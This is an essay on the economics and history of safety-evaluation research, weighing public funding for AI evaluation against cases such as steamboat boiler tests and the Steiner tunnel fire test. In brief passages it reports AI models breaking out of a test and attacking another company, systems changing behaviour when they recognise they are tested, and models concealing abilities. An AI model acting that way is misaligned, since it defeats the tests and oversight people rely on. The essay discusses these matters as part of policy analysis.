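# Does the science of AI safety evaluation need government-funded basic research?

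## The claim and how it can be tested

An AI safety evaluation is a test or study meant to show what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how likely it is to cause harm. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which score and compare systems on a fixed set of tasks. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which specialists try to provoke a system into misbehaving, or uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the system's help. AI companies run many of these evaluations on their own products, while government institutes and third-party evaluators (organisations that test systems they did not build) run others. The results inform decisions about whether to release a system, whether a public agency should buy it, and what the law should require of its developer.

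Some researchers, advocates and US agencies hold that the methods behind such tests will not mature unless governments pay for basic research. They argue that companies lack the incentive to do the work, or the independence to make it believable. The claim draws on an old argument in economics, and it can be checked against history, because people have had to invent ways of measuring safety many times.

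### Running a test and knowing what to test

Anyone with a chatbot and a list of questions can produce a score in an afternoon. Interpreting the score is harder and requires evaluation science, which is the knowledge of what to measure, how to measure it, and what we can conclude from a result.

Suppose a hospital gives a chatbot a multiple-choice medical exam to find out whether its medical advice is safe. The score may depend on how the exam is formatted. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in 2023 that trivial changes to a multiple-choice test, such as labelling the options (1) instead of (A) or adding a space before the answer, could change accuracy by about five percentage points. *We need a Science of Evals*, a call to action from the third-party evaluator Apollo Research, cites this among its evidence that testing was still more art than science. This is a problem of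 reliability, which means getting the same result when a test is repeated under the same conditions. Few people would consider an extra space a change in conditions. The models of 2023 are long out of date, but testers still have to check each new model for the problem.

The hospital could get a steady score by averaging over many formats, and that score might still be a poor guide to how the model does with patients. Exam questions supply the relevant facts, but a frightened patient may leave some out and misread a correct answer. A test has validity if it measures what it claims to measure and predicts what happens outside the test, and repeating a test doesn't make it valid. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in programming, where a model may write code that runs correctly but that its users misunderstand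 and misapply. A benchmark that checks only whether the code runs will miss this. Developers would discover the gap by comparing benchmark scores with what happened after release, and could then add a test of whether people can read the code. The researchers found that such comparisons were rare. They also cite a December 2023 count in which fewer than 6 percent of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with the system.

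Finding out why scores drift, or which scores predict harm, is research. Basic research aims to understand how something works, with no particular product in view. Use-inspired basic research also seeks general understanding, but someone chose the question because solving a practical problem requires the answer. The political scientist Donald Stokes called this kind of research "Pasteur's Quadrant", after the chemist whose work on germs was both deep science and a response to disease. The economist Richard Nelson judged that it makes up by far the largest part of modern science, including university science (Nelson (2006), *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*). Weidinger and colleagues want AI evaluation to move toward use-inspired research too. So when people call for public funding of "basic research" on evaluation, they nearly always mean the use-inspired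 kind.

A chapter on research policy from Harvard's Belfer Center suggests distinguishing basic research from ordinary product testing by asking who benefits. A company that checks whether its next chatbot leaks customer data solves its own problem, whereas finding out why formatting changes test scores helps every tester.

### What the proponents say

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, makes the claim most bluntly. Its *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, published in August 2026 after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and attacked another company, calls the science of AI assurance "a collective good, one that the market will not provide at the pace necessary". The group uses "assurance" to cover testing, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and the effort to make models resist attack. It argues that competition pushes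 companies to spend on more capable models, and that the research is so difficult that even a willing company would make too little progress alone. Philanthropy has tried to fill the gap, but its money and scope are limited. The group concludes that only the federal government can fund the work at the scale and with the consistency it requires.

DARPA's *AI Forge*, a June 2026 guide for university teams seeking money from the Pentagon's research agency, makes a narrower case. It says that certain challenges "lack immediate commercial payoff" and that private industry therefore underfunds them. This refers to the special needs of defence and intelligence work, which involves life-or-death decisions, strict certification and old equipment that new systems must fit, though people quote it as a verdict on AI safety research in general. *AI Forge* also criticises evaluation directly. It says that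 scores on today's static benchmarks do not credibly predict real-world performance, partly because a capable system may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

Weidinger and colleagues are scientists, several of them employed by AI companies, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic. They write that on many safety questions "there are simply no valid, reliable evaluations available yet". They ask for investment and lasting institutions, and they admire what public agencies did for food, drugs and cars, but they never say that the investment has to come from taxes.

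*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), a May 2026 working paper on the economics of benchmarks, treats them as public infrastructure that wears out. As models improve, they solve the easy questions, which then no longer distinguish one model from another. Only the hardest questions remain informative, and writing replacements takes scarce experts whose time is increasingly expensive. The paper's proposed remedy includes "sustained public or quasi-public investment in frontier evaluation infrastructure". Its evidence on the experts' pay comes from micro1, a firm that supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation. That evidence suggests that such people are scarce, but it doesn't measure how much companies or anyone else spend on valid tests.

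### Three different claims

These authors are asking for similar things on different grounds, and it helps to pull the grounds apart.

In the strongest version of the claim, sound methods for judging AI safety will not be developed without public money. In a weaker version, some methods would be developed anyway, but public money makes the science better or brings it sooner. The third version is about independence. It holds that a test is compromised when the company being tested controls it, so any funder without a stake in the result would do, whether a government, a foundation, an insurer or a pool of rival firms.

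Americans for Responsible Innovation shifts between claims about speed and necessity. Its phrase "at the pace necessary" concerns speed, while its statement that no other actor can fund the work concerns necessity. DARPA's document is closer to a claim about speed and direction, since the agency hopes to lower the risk of certain lines of research until AI companies find them worth paying for. Esposito and Zhang argue both that companies will underspend and that they will skew benchmarks in their own favour. These problems need different remedies, because a government could spend heavily on tests that the companies still design.

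Different evidence would count against each version. A single mature safety-testing method developed with private money would show that public funding isn't necessary in general, though it might still be necessary for AI. The claim about speed and quality could hold despite many such examples, because it requires only a plausible estimate of what public money added. Assessing the claim about independence means finding out who could suppress or reshape a bad result, not just who funded the work. Government funding doesn't guarantee independence, because a state that wants to buy a technology, or to get it before a rival state does, has its own stake in the results.

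### Why a market might supply too little

Two papers by economists connected with the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked largely for the US military, gave the economic argument its standard form. Nelson published the first in 1959. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives the fuller version, as follows.

Research produces information, which costs almost nothing to share with one more person once it exists, so society does best when everyone who can use it gets it free. But a producer who gives it away earns nothing, and so has little reason to produce it. If the producer charges, some people who would have benefited go without.

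Charging for information is difficult in any case. A buyer can't tell what it is worth until he has seen it, and by then he has it and can pass it on. Patents help a little, but no patent law could be subtle enough to charge everyone who uses a discovery. In Arrow's example, which is about testing, elaborate tests show that a metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that reason is using the discovery, and so is a rival who decides because of it to examine chemically related metals.

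Nobody can predict what research will yield, and this risk also discourages firms from investing in it. A firm can't sensibly insure against failure, because the insurance would weaken its incentive to succeed. A large company with many projects can act as its own insurer, but Arrow thought this was an imperfect solution.

These problems are worst for basic research, because its results are used mainly in further research. A firm can profit from them only by keeping them from others, which slows everyone down. The abstract of Nelson's *Reflections* adds that it is better for a basic result to be public, because it often makes many inventions possible and their range is unpredictable. Economists call the benefits that go to others spillovers. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for public support of research and development* (1998), spillovers raise the return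 to society but not to the firm that paid for the research.

Esposito and Zhang apply this reasoning to benchmarks. Let I be what someone spends on making a test valid, B the validity that results, V(B) what that validity is worth to society, and C(I) the cost. Society does best to go on spending until the last unit brings in as much as it costs:

V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

A private maker collects only a fraction α of the value, where α is less than one, and so stops when

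α × V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

which happens at a lower level of spending. Some invented numbers show how much lower. Say that a test on which its maker spends I million dollars is worth 20√I million to everyone together. Society gains from spending up to 100 million. A maker who captures 30 percent of the value stops at 9 million.

Arrow's argument seems to apply well to evaluation methods. If a company finds a dependable way to detect when a model is concealing its abilities, publishing the method gives it to competitors, but keeping it secret prevents regulators from checking the company's claims. A better test may also reveal faults that cost the company sales, a disincentive that was absent from Arrow's example of the metal.

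Esposito and Zhang are more careful about the limits of their argument than some who cite it. The argument predicts that there will be some private research, but too little. In the invented example the private maker still spends 9 million, which might be plenty for some purposes. The size of the shortfall depends entirely on α, which Esposito and Zhang assume is below one but do not estimate. Some benchmarks are also not fully public goods, which many people can use at once and whose makers cannot easily charge for them. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping live test questions secret so that developers can't train models on them, and whoever holds the secret questions can charge for taking the test. It is much harder to keep others from using the knowledge of how to write good questions.

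Arrow wanted "the government or some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria" to make up the shortfall, and he mentioned research institutes funded by industry and by private philanthropy. He also passed on a warning from his RAND colleague Charles Hitch that governments tend to avoid risky research and to centralise too much. By 2006, Nelson had come to think that treating universities and public laboratories only as remedies for market failure gave a distorted picture of them. He still held, as in 1959, that basic research is generally better done there than in company laboratories, because people there are used to publishing everything they find. This argument for universities and public laboratories applies whoever funds the research.

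### Who else could pay

One reason to doubt the claim is that AI companies already have the models, the computing power and much of the skilled staff that the research needs. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a Federation of American Scientists memo that asks for federal money, concedes that much of the critical expertise is in universities, start-ups and leading AI companies and no longer in government laboratories. It also accepts that companies will fix failures that reduce their revenue, such as a chatbot that treats customers badly or a self-driving car that crashes. But it expects gaps in costly fundamental work with little immediate return, and in dealing with harms that arise when many AI systems interact and nobody can say which owner is liable.

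Private laboratories have also done first-rate basic research. Nelson, who studied the history of the transistor, describes how William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built an amplifier that worked for reasons they had not predicted. To explain this, Shockley went back to the physics of semiconductors, and that work eventually won him a Nobel Prize. But Bell Laboratories belonged to the American telephone monopoly, which could wait for a return in a way that companies racing one another may not be able to.

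The biochemist Terence Kealey has argued that government should leave science alone because industry and philanthropists will pay for the research society needs. Nelson replied in a review, *A Science Funding Contrarian*, in Issues in Science and Technology, with an example from Kealey's own field. For-profit firms develop nearly all modern drugs with private money, but they rely heavily on knowledge produced with public money. This is a good reply to the view that public funding does nothing, but it is weaker evidence that nobody else could have paid for that research.

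Some AI evaluations have been within the means of private funders. Weidinger and colleagues report that one run of HELM, a broad benchmark from Stanford, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for commercial models, plus 20,000 hours on high-end Nvidia chips for the open ones. Anthropic and Microsoft waived their fees. This was a steep rise for researchers used to benchmarks that ran on a laptop in a few hours, but a small sum for an AI company or a large foundation. Weidinger and colleagues expect the next generation of tests to need more resources. Finding out whether a benchmark is valid also costs more than running it, and may take years of following what users do.

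Funding alone does not give outsiders enough access to study a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. They need the owner's permission for any access beyond what ordinary customers get. The Federation of American Scientists' plan reflects this by having companies contribute model access and computing credits, while government pays for people and administration and universities supply researchers. Apollo Research asked public bodies to pay through grants, and asked the big laboratories to pay as well because they profit from better methods. If access is the main constraint, a larger federal budget will help less than hoped unless something else, perhaps a law or a contract, secures that access.

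### Attempts to measure what basic research contributes

Theory can't establish how large the shortfall is. Arrow doubted that anyone could easily calculate the returns to research even after it was done, and two American studies in the 1960s proved him right.

Project Hindsight, a Department of Defense study, identified some 700 steps in science and engineering that had made about twenty weapon systems better than their predecessors. Around nine in ten were advances in technology, and well under 1 percent came from science that nobody had directed towards a need. TRACES, which the IIT Research Institute carried out for the National Science Foundation and published in 1968, examined five civilian innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder. It credited about 70 percent of the key events behind them to research with no practical mission.

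Both results can be true. Hindsight looked back roughly twenty years, while TRACES went back fifty or more and found that mission-free research was concentrated two to three decades before the innovation, mostly too early for Hindsight to count. The studies also classified research differently. Hindsight went by whether a defence need had motivated the work, so a physicist seeking general understanding while working on an Air Force problem counted as doing directed research. Use-inspired basic research almost disappears under that classification. It probably also matters that TRACES was sponsored by the agency that funds basic science. Anyone who asks how much "basic research" contributed to a safety test will face the same problems, and can get nearly any answer by changing the starting date.

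More recent research uses better methods to study a narrower question. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat, 2019) examined grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Quirks in the agency's rules gave some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise, so the study could separate the effect of the money from the merit of the field. An extra $10 million led to two to three more patents by private firms. Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the same point about NIH and adds that the funding did not crowd out private investment.

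This is respectable evidence that public research can increase private invention, but it's uncertain whether the finding applies to safety testing. Patents are a poor measure of a test method's value, because a test method does the most good when everyone may use it. Drug companies also have a huge market for their inventions and regulators who demand proof that their products work, while AI companies face no equally general demand. The study measures the effect of adding a little money to a system that already has a lot, so it supports the claim that public money speeds things up but doesn't show whether that money is necessary. The study, Hindsight and TRACES provide no evidence about independence.

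### Five questions for each case

Histories of particular methods can come closer to testing the claim. Eight older technologies each needed a way of measuring safety or performance that did not exist at first: steamboat boilers, fire-resistant buildings, aircraft, medicines, cars, nuclear reactors, secure computers, and machines that recognise speech and faces. AI evaluation provides two more cases, one private and one governmental. The same five questions apply to all ten cases.

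An account of who paid for the research has to separate tax money from legal requirements, because a government can require companies to fund tests without spending much itself. It also has to separate the cost of researching a method from the routine cost of using it, which someone else may pay.

Testing the claim also requires asking who devised the method and who ran the tests. The source of funding doesn't answer the first question, because public money can go to a company's engineers and private money to a professor. The second question most clearly tests the claim about independence. If companies ran their own tests and the results were still trustworthy, something other than the tester's identity must have protected the results, such as a fixed procedure or an inspector with access to the raw data.

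How did the method become a standard, meaning an agreed written requirement or test procedure, voluntary or legally binding? Even a sound method protects people only if it is adopted. Insurers, large buyers, professional societies and legislatures can all get a method adopted, and research funding may have little to do with it.

The last question is what would probably have happened without public money. This can't be established outright from documents, but it helps to know whether private parties were already working on the same problem when the government stepped in, or had tried earlier and given up, and whether another country reached the same method by a different route. It also helps to know whether the research needed something only a state had, and whether the people who could have paid for it stood to lose from the result. A judgement based on such evidence will be a matter of degree.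 It will also be biased, because methods that someone funded are better documented than methods that were never developed for lack of a sponsor.

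## Steamboat boilers and the first federally funded experiments

A steamboat's boiler was a riveted iron cylinder that held water over a fire. In the early nineteenth century, American steamboat boilers burst often. The economists Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, cite an estimate by the historian Louis Hunter that explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. Most explosions happened on the Mississippi, the Ohio and other western rivers, where boats used crude but powerful high-pressure engines.

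Some people proposed remedies for boiler explosions long before anyone understood the cause. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, a panel that advised the Philadelphia city council in 1817 wanted boilers tested much as gunsmiths tested gun barrels, and wanted each boiler to have two safety valves, one of them locked so the crew could not tamper with it. The panel reached no firm view on why boilers exploded, and the state legislature ignored its advice.

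### How the Treasury came to pay

The first efforts to find the cause were private. The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society founded in 1824 to bring science to craftsmen and manufacturers, offered a silver medal in 1827 for a way of making boilers less likely to explode, but nobody won it. In 1830 members of the institute argued that nobody would agree to regulation until the explosions had been explained. They thought the research needed a body whose reputation would "place their motives beyond suspicion", and that the institute had such a reputation. Its managers appointed a committee of seventeen, which included the locomotive builder Matthias Baldwin and the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache.

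The committee had no money for experiments. The institute had just finished a costly study of waterpower, and members doubted that the donors who had paid for it would give again so soon. The committee settled for sending out questionnaires and reviewing existing records.

Meanwhile, the *Helen McGregor* had blown up at Memphis in February 1830, killing perhaps sixty people, and Congress had asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. Steamboat owners and officers refused to help the two investigators he hired. In August, Ingham read about the institute's committee in a newspaper and offered it money. Bache drew up a list of experiments that would cost about $1,500, and Ingham approved it. Historians often call this funding the first federal grant for scientific research.

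The government paid for a project that other people had already conceived and staffed. The sum was small, and donors who had supported the waterpower study might have raised it within a few years. The steamboat owners probably would not have contributed, since they wouldn't even answer questions. Without the Treasury's money, the experiments would most likely have happened later or on a smaller scale.

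### Testing the rival explanations

Bache, who taught natural philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania, supervised two subcommittees. One studied steam and explosions. It used a glass boiler fourteen inches long, in which the experimenters could watch the water, and an iron boiler three feet long in a brick furnace. Both boilers had thermometers and gauges. The other subcommittee studied the strength of boiler metals.

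Supporters of one popular theory believed that water touching red-hot iron in a boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. British engineers who discussed the same idea objected that the hot iron would absorb some of the oxygen and spoil the explosive mixture. The Philadelphia experimenters concluded that water did not decompose in this way inside a boiler.

Another theory tried to explain why, in engineers' experience, boilers tended to explode when the water was low. A reputable steam engineer held that the dry metal became so hot that any fresh water turned instantly into steam and burst the boiler. The subcommittee tested this by injecting water into a boiler full of very hot steam. The pressure fell, and the more water they added, the further it fell. Low water was dangerous instead because metal that no water touched grew weaker as it heated and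 cooled, until it could no longer hold an ordinary working pressure.

The great majority of explosions happened at or near docks, where crews kept the fire burning so they could leave quickly. But the pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat did. An engineer who believed in the flash of steam would be afraid to add water, when he should have feared the damage to the metal.

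Western steamboat men also believed that only a sudden rise in pressure could burst a boiler. To test this, the experimenters took boilers to an abandoned quarry outside Philadelphia and raised the pressure gradually. The boilers still exploded, so an engineer who watched only for sudden jumps could miss a dangerous gradual rise.

That left the question of how much pressure a given metal could bear. Walter Johnson, a chemist and geologist, led the subcommittee on metals. He built machines to pull on samples of cast iron, wrought iron, cast steel and copper at high temperatures and measure their strength, and was the first person in the United States to attempt this kind of research. Builders could use his figures in their calculations whichever theory of explosions they preferred.

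The committee also tested the safety devices. Crews judged the water level by opening small taps (gauge cocks) at different heights on the boiler. In a passage quoted in the mariners' forum thread *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, the historian John G. Burke reports that the experimenters found the taps misleading and a glass tube much more reliable, as long as it was free of sediment. French law already required plugs made of an alloy that melted at a set temperature, to sound an alarm or let out steam. The Philadelphia group discovered that steam pressure could squeeze some of the ingredients out of the alloy, which changed how it behaved. Bache solved this by enclosing the alloy in a metal tube, which let the heat reach it but kept the pressure off.

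### Two steamboat laws

The institute sent Congress its report on explosions in 1836 and its report on metals in 1837. It recommended a system of inspection and certification, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties for breaking the rules. Congress showed little interest until April 1838, when the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. White (2019), in *Blood and Steam*, gives the death toll as 81, while Langlois and colleagues give 151. White argues that the fear of sudden, random death led to the regulation that followed, without a broader change in Americans' views of government.

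Under the Steamboat Act of 1838, judges appointed inspectors when a boat's owner or master applied for one. The U.S. Congress tried to make the inspectors independent by excluding anyone with an interest in manufacturing boilers or steam engines. But an inspector's only income from the job was the $5 that the boat owner paid for each inspection. The law gave inspectors no criteria for judging a boiler. Langlois and colleagues write that the inspections were often perfunctory, when they were not fraudulent, and that even a careful look at a boiler was almost useless without a pressure test. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence unless he could show otherwise. But few people sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

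A steamboat that lingered at the dock with its fire low lost time and money every day, while explosions were rare, so owners had some incentive to take risks. Opponents of stricter rules nevertheless argued, as the Senate Committee on Commerce summarised it in 1840, that nobody could suppose owners would neglect the safety of their own vessels. Defenders of AI companies could make the same argument today.

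Knowledge of the experiments spread slowly. Besides publishing the report in its own journal, the institute printed only 500 copies, and few people on the rivers knew of it. In a later amendment to the steamboat law, the U.S. Congress was still asking examiners whether water pressure was the best test of a boiler, and how copper compared with iron in strength. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents, Edmund Burke, issued a new report with long abstracts of the Franklin Institute's work, and the government printed 10,000 copies.

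The Act of 1852 was much stronger. According to Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*, it created a federal Steamboat Inspection Service, and the President appointed nine supervising inspectors. The inspectors licensed engineers and pilots. Once a year they filled each boiler with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times its working pressure, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. This hydrostatic test is safer than testing with steam because water stores little energy, so a boiler that fails tends to leak rather than explode. The law also required stamped iron plate, an adequate water supply and a locked safety valve. The government now paid for inspection, as western owners had wanted. The law did not cover ferries or tugs.

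Two of these provisions, the proof test and the locked valve, closely resemble what Philadelphia's panel had recommended in 1817, thirteen years before the Treasury spent anything on research. The experiments gave Congress better reasons and better numbers for such rules, but people had already thought of the basic test.

### A safety device that engineers rejected

One product of the research fared badly once the government promoted it. In 1850 Cadwallader Evans, an inventor in Pittsburgh, perfected a "safety guard" that used a fusible alloy to warn the engineer of dangerous heat in the boiler. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, calls it the direct product of a government-funded laboratory. The guard had distinguished supporters. A steamboat captain who had watched the *Knoxville* explode at New Orleans in 1850 said he would willingly stand over a set of boilers fitted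 with it and defy anyone to blow them up.

After 1852 the Treasury strongly promoted the device, and by 1855 hundreds of boats had it. Officials saw it as a safeguard against drunken or ignorant engineers. The engineers called the guards "humbug" and "intolerable nuisances" and resented losing control of their own machinery, and by the early 1860s they had won the dispute.

The engineers who resisted the guard may have had good reason, since Bernhardt says it apparently did not work well. In 1854, when the Treasury was already promoting the guard, the chemist James Booth was still experimenting to get an accurate alloy. Bache's work had shown that an alloy plug could mislead and had suggested a remedy. But laboratory work had not settled whether the remedy would hold up month after month on a dirty river, and the engineers knew the most about that.

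### Was it the research or the regulation?

John G. Burke's "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966) gave the standard account of what made steamboats safer. Burke argued that public outcry and the efforts of scientifically knowledgeable citizens overcame a belief that owners' self-interest would protect the public. In his account, the country moved in stages from a failed free market to effective federal regulation. Langlois and colleagues examined whether the market had been failing.

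They improved on earlier work by counting traffic as well as explosions. Denault had used vessel registers and estimates of river travel to calculate how many miles passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers each year. The total rose from about 50 million person-miles in 1825 to about 2.8 billion in 1860, while explosions fell from 0.080 per million person-miles to 0.002. There were bad years, above all 1830, but the long decline began well before any federal law.

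To separate the effect of the laws from the trend, the economists fitted this equation to the yearly figures:

ln(explosion rate) = a + b × year + c × ln(average age of boats) + d × ln(people per boat) + e × R

R is 0 through 1852 and 1 from 1853 onwards, so e measures any sudden change when the new law took effect. The estimate of b was −0.176, meaning the explosion rate fell by about 16 percent a year, holding the age and crowding of the boats constant. The estimate of e was −1.049, a further drop of about 65 percent. The corresponding drop in the death rate was about 83 percent. A similar variable for the 1838 law never had a statistically significant effect.

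They then projected the trend from before the 1852 law to estimate what would have happened without it. Multiplying their rates by their traffic figures gives about 131 expected explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with the 47 that happened. The difference is large but uncertain, because it rests on eight years with three to ten explosions each. The paper also tests whether the pattern had changed, but that test contains an arithmetic error. It reports a test statistic of 5.31, while its own figures give about 3.9, which is still above the threshold of 2.71.

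Steamboat equipment was also improving around 1852. Boats were adopting the "doctor pump", which addressed the danger at the docks by feeding water to the boiler while the boat stood still. Glass gauges became practical around 1850, when makers found a glass that steam did not cloud. Builders were also replacing brittle cast-iron boiler ends with wrought iron. These improvements probably account for some of the 65 percent. The law itself sped up the adoption of gauges, which makes it even harder to divide the credit.

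Langlois and colleagues nonetheless suggest that federal research "may have been more significant for increased safety" than federal regulation. Their data offer little support for this. Their equation has no variable for the research, so they can't compare its effect with that of the law. Explosion rates had already fallen steeply by 1829, before the experiments began. The economists found no significant change at 1838, which is also a fair test of the institute's reports, published in the two years before. They also found none when they tried 1848 and 1850 as alternative turning points, on either side of the Patent Office's widely printed report.

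This doesn't rule out a benefit from the research. Knowledge that spread slowly from one boatyard to another would appear in the figures as part of the general trend, with no sudden break. But the equation can't separate that benefit from the effects of craftsmen's countless small improvements, which Hunter thought counted for far more than formal inventions, or of the shift towards boats with fewer owners, who had more reason to supervise their crews.

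The comparison supports Burke more than the economists' introduction implies. The economists are right that travel was becoming safer without federal rules, but Burke was also right that the 1852 law helped. People at the time had good reason to feel that the problem was not going away, because traffic grew so fast that the number of explosions hardly changed. The economists' figures imply 14 explosions on the western rivers in 1838 and 16 in 1852, and there were five in 1853.

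Explosions continued after the law took effect. Scientific American's *Steamboat Accidents*, written soon afterward, complained of a great number of accidents and described a burst flue on the *New World* that killed at least seven people, although the engineer was experienced and cautious. Osborne notes, however, that by 1860 the same magazine reported that deaths from steamboat explosions were at their lowest since the new inspections began. Collisions were by then killing three times as many people as explosions.

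### Boilers on land

The steamboat laws did not cover factory boilers. *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (Bartrip, 1980) describes how explosions in mid-nineteenth-century Britain led to official inquiries and frequent demands for government action. Manufacturers acted before Parliament did. William Fairbairn, a Manchester engineer and boiler maker who had studied the causes of explosions, founded an association to promote boiler safety, according to Electric Scotland. *On Steam Boiler Explosions* (Marten, 1866) presented records of explosions to Britain's mechanical engineers and discussed inspection as a way to prevent them.

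In the same year, businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. It sold insurance together with regular inspection, and much of Arrow's argument for public funding doesn't apply to this arrangement. An insurer that learns why boilers fail gains much of the value of that knowledge through fewer claims, and it keeps that benefit even if it publishes its findings. The company published accounts of explosions in its magazine, *The Locomotive*, which anyone could read. Boilers also failed often and visibly enough for an insurer to learn from experience whether its inspectors were judging them well.

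American industry still lacked a common set of rules for building boilers. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts responded with detailed construction rules, Ohio followed, and manufacturers faced the possibility of different rules in every state. In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional body, appointed a committee to write a uniform code. The 1914 edition, which the society issued in 1915, set requirements for materials, plate thickness, joints and safety valves.

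The ASME code is the strongest evidence in the history of boilers that a sound safety standard does not need a federal research programme, because engineers wrote it without one. Government still contributed to its success, since state rules created the demand for a uniform code, and states and cities later gave the code legal force by adopting it. The engineers could also draw on nearly eighty years of strength tests, which in America began with Johnson's, paid for by the Treasury. Meanwhile, fire insurers, who had backed the founding of Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, were paying for their own safety tests.

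## How a private fire test misled builders and was replaced

The fire insurers' venture, Underwriters Laboratories (UL), grew out of worries about electric lighting. William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, examined the wiring at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair for insurers and then opened a small laboratory to test electrical goods. Manufacturers began paying UL to test their products, and UL published lists of those that passed. Insurers and city inspectors relied on these lists, so manufacturers had good reason to pay for testing even though their products might fail.

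This system started without public research. The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), the federal measurement laboratory later renamed NIST, did not open until 1901. It then spent half a century studying how long walls, floors and columns could withstand a fire. According to *Center for Fire Research in the 70s*, a chapter of NIST's own history, this work was mature by the 1960s, and American cities no longer lost large buildings built and maintained to code. Builders also needed to know how fast flames would spread along a wall or ceiling, and for that they relied on a test from UL.

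### The tunnel and its index

Albert Steiner, a UL engineer, developed the apparatus, still called the Steiner tunnel. The American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM), a private body whose committees write technical standards, adopted it in 1950 as E84 (Houser 2017, *Introduction to ASTM E84*).

The tunnel is 25 feet long, 18 inches wide and a foot deep. A 24-foot sample of the material forms nearly all of its ceiling. Two gas burners at one end throw a flame 4.5 feet along the tunnel, in a controlled flow of air. For ten minutes, observers watch through windows and record how far the fire spreads beyond the burner flame, up to a maximum of 19.5 feet.

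Parker (1983), in *An Assessment of Correlations Between Laboratory and Full Scale Experiments*, a study by an NBS researcher, explains how testers turn these observations into a flame-spread index. They plot distance against time. If the flame retreats, they keep the curve at the furthest point it reached. They then measure the area A under the curve, in foot-minutes, and calculate:

index = 0.515 × A, if A is 97.5 or less

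index = 4900 / (195 − A), if A is more than 97.5

Asbestos-cement board, which doesn't burn, sets the zero of the scale, and red oak flooring originally set the 100 mark. Flames reach the end of a red oak sample in about five and a half minutes. If they advance steadily, A comes to about 141 and the index to 91. The National Insulation Association's *A Focus on Insulation and Surface-Burning Characteristics* gives a similar figure for red oak, about 90. The formula that testers used until 1976 gave 100. Building codes put materials with an index up to 25 in Class A, up to 75 in Class B and up to 200 in Class C.

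Flames that spread at very different speeds can get the same index, although many people mistook the index for a speed. In Parker's example, a flame that spreads steadily to the end of the tunnel over the full ten minutes scores 50, and so does one that travels halfway in a few seconds and then stops.

For ordinary building materials this hardly mattered. NBS researchers lined the walls and ceiling in one corner of a room with each of five common materials in turn and set fire to a stack of wood there. The average temperature in the upper half of the room peaked at 803°C with melamine hardboard, which had an index of 226, and at only 107°C with asbestos board. The tunnel test had ranked all five in the right order. In a mobile-home corridor, replacing wall panelling rated 194 with panelling rated 55 cut the peak temperature from 694°C to 259°C. The ranking was less dependable when the ceiling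 was combustible too, but the tunnel ratings usually separated dangerous panels from safe ones.

### Why foam passed

Americans used about 18 billion pounds of plastics in 1970, up from 3.5 billion in 1955 (Anyos, 1972, *Report to the National Commission on Fire Prevention and Control*). The new products included rigid foams, light boards full of gas bubbles that insulated very well. Many of these foams did well in the tunnel test when treated with fire retardants. Then, in the early 1970s, disastrous fires broke out in rooms lined with treated foam.

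UL's own engineers reproduced the problem. In a study published in 1975, they lined an 8-by-12-foot room with one material at a time and lit a 20-pound stack of wood in a corner. With two foams rated 22 and 23, both class A, fire engulfed the room in 80 and 100 seconds, while plywood rated 178 took much longer. Part of the foams' times was the time the wood took to build up heat. When NBS used a gas burner, which supplied its full heat at once, a foam rated 30 brought a room to flashover, the point at which the whole room is burning, in 18 seconds.

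These were failures of validity, so running the tunnel more carefully would not have fixed them. Parker tried to explain them with a simple model. In it, q is the heat, in kilowatts, that each square metre of burning material gives off, and f is the area of flame that each kilowatt sustains. He estimated f at 0.022 square metres from measurements in the tunnel. The product fq is the area of flame that one square metre of burning material produces.

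If fq is greater than one, the flame reaches past the burning area, ignites fresh material and keeps going. If fq is less than one, the material can't sustain a fire without help. The tunnel's burners provide some help, so the flame extends a certain distance and stops:

greatest distance = 4.5 feet × fq / (1 − fq)

One polyurethane foam gave off about 23 kilowatts per square metre, which makes fq about 0.51. The equation predicts its flame will stop about 4.5 feet beyond the burners' flame. In the tunnel it stopped at 5.5 feet, and the foam scored 28.

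But q depends on the surroundings, because a surface gives off more heat when more heat falls on it. The sample in the tunnel faces a bare floor, whereas the walls and ceiling of a burning room radiate heat onto one another. If this doubles the foam's output to 46 kilowatts per square metre, fq is 1.01 and the flame keeps spreading.

The foam is also light, so it takes little heat to ignite. Parker calculated that the surface of a typical foam would ignite after about four or five seconds under the flame, compared with 49 seconds for red oak. In the tunnel, the flame on a foam therefore reached its limit almost at once and stayed there for the rest of the ten minutes. Observers saw this happen, but the index gave them almost no way to record how fast the flame had spread.

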